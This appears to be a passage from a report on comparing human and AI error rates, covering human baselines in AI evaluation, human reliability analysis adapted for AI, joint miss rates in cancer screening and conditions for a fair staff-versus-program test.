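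*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) argues that most failures of AI agents are harmless but a few are catastrophic. A test can easily miss the catastrophic ones. If an agent fails catastrophically on one task in 1,000, a 300-task test has a 74% chance of including none of these failures.

### Advice on human baselines

A human baseline is the human score against which researchers judge an AI system. Several organisations and research teams have published advice on measuring one.

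*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI on chemical and biological topics, asks developers to state how many people they tested and how the human test differed from the AI test. It asks developers who have no human baseline to explain why.

NAAIMES, formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, is a network of government bodies from nine countries and the European Union. Its *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends that evaluators validate their human baselines and make them statistically robust. It also says that evaluators should always score answers the same way, but may need to prompt each model differently to find out what it can do.

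*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a proposal from Google DeepMind, recommends giving people and AI systems the same instructions, examples, response format and tools. It also recommends testing a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. This sample suits the paper's purpose of comparing AI with general human abilities, but it would be a poor baseline for medical screening. A mammogram program that reads scans better than the average adult may still be no use to a hospital, which needs to know how the program compares with radiologists.

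Kang and colleagues recommend letting people read the question first and take as long as they like. They also want researchers to report the image's size and resolution, how many people answered each question and how often they agreed.

Testing people and machines under identical conditions is not always fair, because a person may need a large screen and a rest break, while a language model may need its records in small batches. For a decision about real work, it seems better to test each as an employer would use them, with the same items and scoring. Burnell and colleagues accept that general tests cannot replace testing a system on the job it will do.

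### Bringing AI into human reliability analysis

Most HRA methods predate modern AI. Skogstad, Boring and Hayes (2024), in *Challenges in Applying Human Reliability Analysis in Systems Containing Artificial Intelligence*, discuss how analysts might adapt them. An analyst could treat an AI system as part of the equipment, as a source of complexity or as something that requires training. Most methods already have factors for these, but nobody set their values with AI in mind. If the system keeps learning, the analysis will also soon be out of date.

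A larger concern is how AI changes the person's job. Someone who almost never has to act may lose skill and attention, and an analyst could easily overestimate that person's ability to take over. The extreme case has been described as "99.9999% boredom and 0.0001% not realizing you should have taken control". Changes in training, staffing and status could also affect reliability in ways that human reliability analysis does not usually cover.

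Andreas Bye, who works on the Halden project, argues in *AI and Operational Boundaries* (2026) that most modern human reliability methods start from the person's role, so analysts can still use them when the technology around that person changes. He is much less confident about AI itself, writing that engineers may be pleased with a system that is right 94% of the time, but nuclear process control needs failure rates of about one in 100,000 or lower.

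This comparison is a little unfair to AI, since people do not meet that standard either. A 6% error rate is towards the upper end of the usual range for human error probabilities, and even the lowest probabilities in the NRC's recent method are 0.01%. Nuclear plants are safe because backup systems catch both human and machine failures.

Bye also suggests keeping operators alert by having a language model deliberately mix bad advice with good, which he calls a "wild idea." Airports already do something similar by adding test images to the X-rays of real bags.

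To estimate how often a person and a program both miss a target, an analyst needs one conditional probability:

Both miss = program's miss rate × person's miss rate on the targets that the program missed

In the small British experiment that Sánchez describes, AI prompts raised readers' miss rate from 29% to 61% for cancers the AI had failed to mark. If a program misses 20% of cancers, the share missed by both the program and the reader is 5.8% at the lower rate and 12.2% at the higher. An analyst who took the reader's miss rate from a test without AI would therefore underestimate that share by about half.

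There is little research of this kind. *The Digital Divide in Process Safety* (2023) listed joint analysis of AI failure and human error as a gap in its field, and *From Checklists to Chatbots* (2025) found a gap in direct applications of generative AI to traditional HRA methods. According to *A Comprehensive Review of Human Error in Risk-Informed Decision Making* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), AI should improve HRA's predictions, but this will require richer data, transparent algorithms and rigorous validation.

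Some researchers now use AI to simulate human operators. *TEAM-SimHRA* (Xiao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) simulates a nuclear control-room team with several language models to study failures that conventional HRA handles badly, such as junior staff keeping quiet when a senior colleague is wrong. However, if the simulated operators are copies of one model, they may share more errors than a real crew would, and the simulation would then underestimate how often one operator catches another's mistake.

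### HEPs as a rough benchmark

Many organisations have never measured their staff's error rates, so an HEP may be the only human figure available. Using one is probably better than assuming that people make no mistakes, which is easy to do when attention is on a program's errors. To estimate an HEP, the analyst also has to define the error, count the opportunities for it and describe the working conditions, all of which a later measurement will need.

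A rough HEP is sometimes enough to show whether a person or a program misses more errors. If the clerk's estimated miss rate is 10% and the estimate is accurate to within a factor of ten, the true rate is at least 1%. A program that misses 0.5% of the same bad orders would then catch more of them than the clerk, but we would still need to know how many false alarms it raises.

More than a quarter of the estimates in Kirwan's test were off by more than a factor of ten. The choice of method and task description also leaves a lot of room for bias. Suppose a program with a 2% miss rate is compared with a clerk. A software company could use THERP's checking value of 0.1 for the clerk, which would make the program look five times better. With TESEO's value of 0.005, which a trade union could choose, the program would look four times worse. None of these values covers false alarms.

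The human error rates are also based on old equipment. Boring (2014), in *Human Reliability Analysis for Digital Human-Machine Interfaces*, complained that no HRA method had guidance on digital screens and controls. THERP's table for checking displays had seven entries for analogue meters and one for digital indicators of the kind used in control rooms in 1983. Skogstad and colleagues note that analysts have kept using THERP across many industries and with newer technology. This shows that the method is convenient, but it doesn't show that its values still apply.

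An HEP therefore seems reasonable for deciding whether a program is worth testing, but too imprecise for deciding whether it should replace a person, unless the gap between their error rates is very large.

### Conditions for a fair comparison

An organisation that wants to compare its staff with a program should:

- Give both the same items, with targets about as rare and as difficult as in normal work.
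- Count errors per item or per finished job, whichever matters for the decision, and use the same unit for both.
- Use an answer key that does not rely on either one's decisions.
- Compare miss rates at the same false-alarm rate, or state in advance how much worse a miss is.
- Test staff during ordinary shifts, and test the program on recent data that its developers have not seen.
- Run the program more than once and record which items it misses each time.
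- Record how serious each mistake is.
- If people will work with the program, test them together as well as separately.

The test also needs enough targets. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between miss rates of 10% and 5%, the staff and the program would each have to judge about 430 targets. If 1% of items are targets, that means about 43,000 items. Few organisations could pay staff to check that many just for a test, so most will have to plant known targets in the normal queue. Planted targets can improve the staff's performance, so they are better spread over several months.
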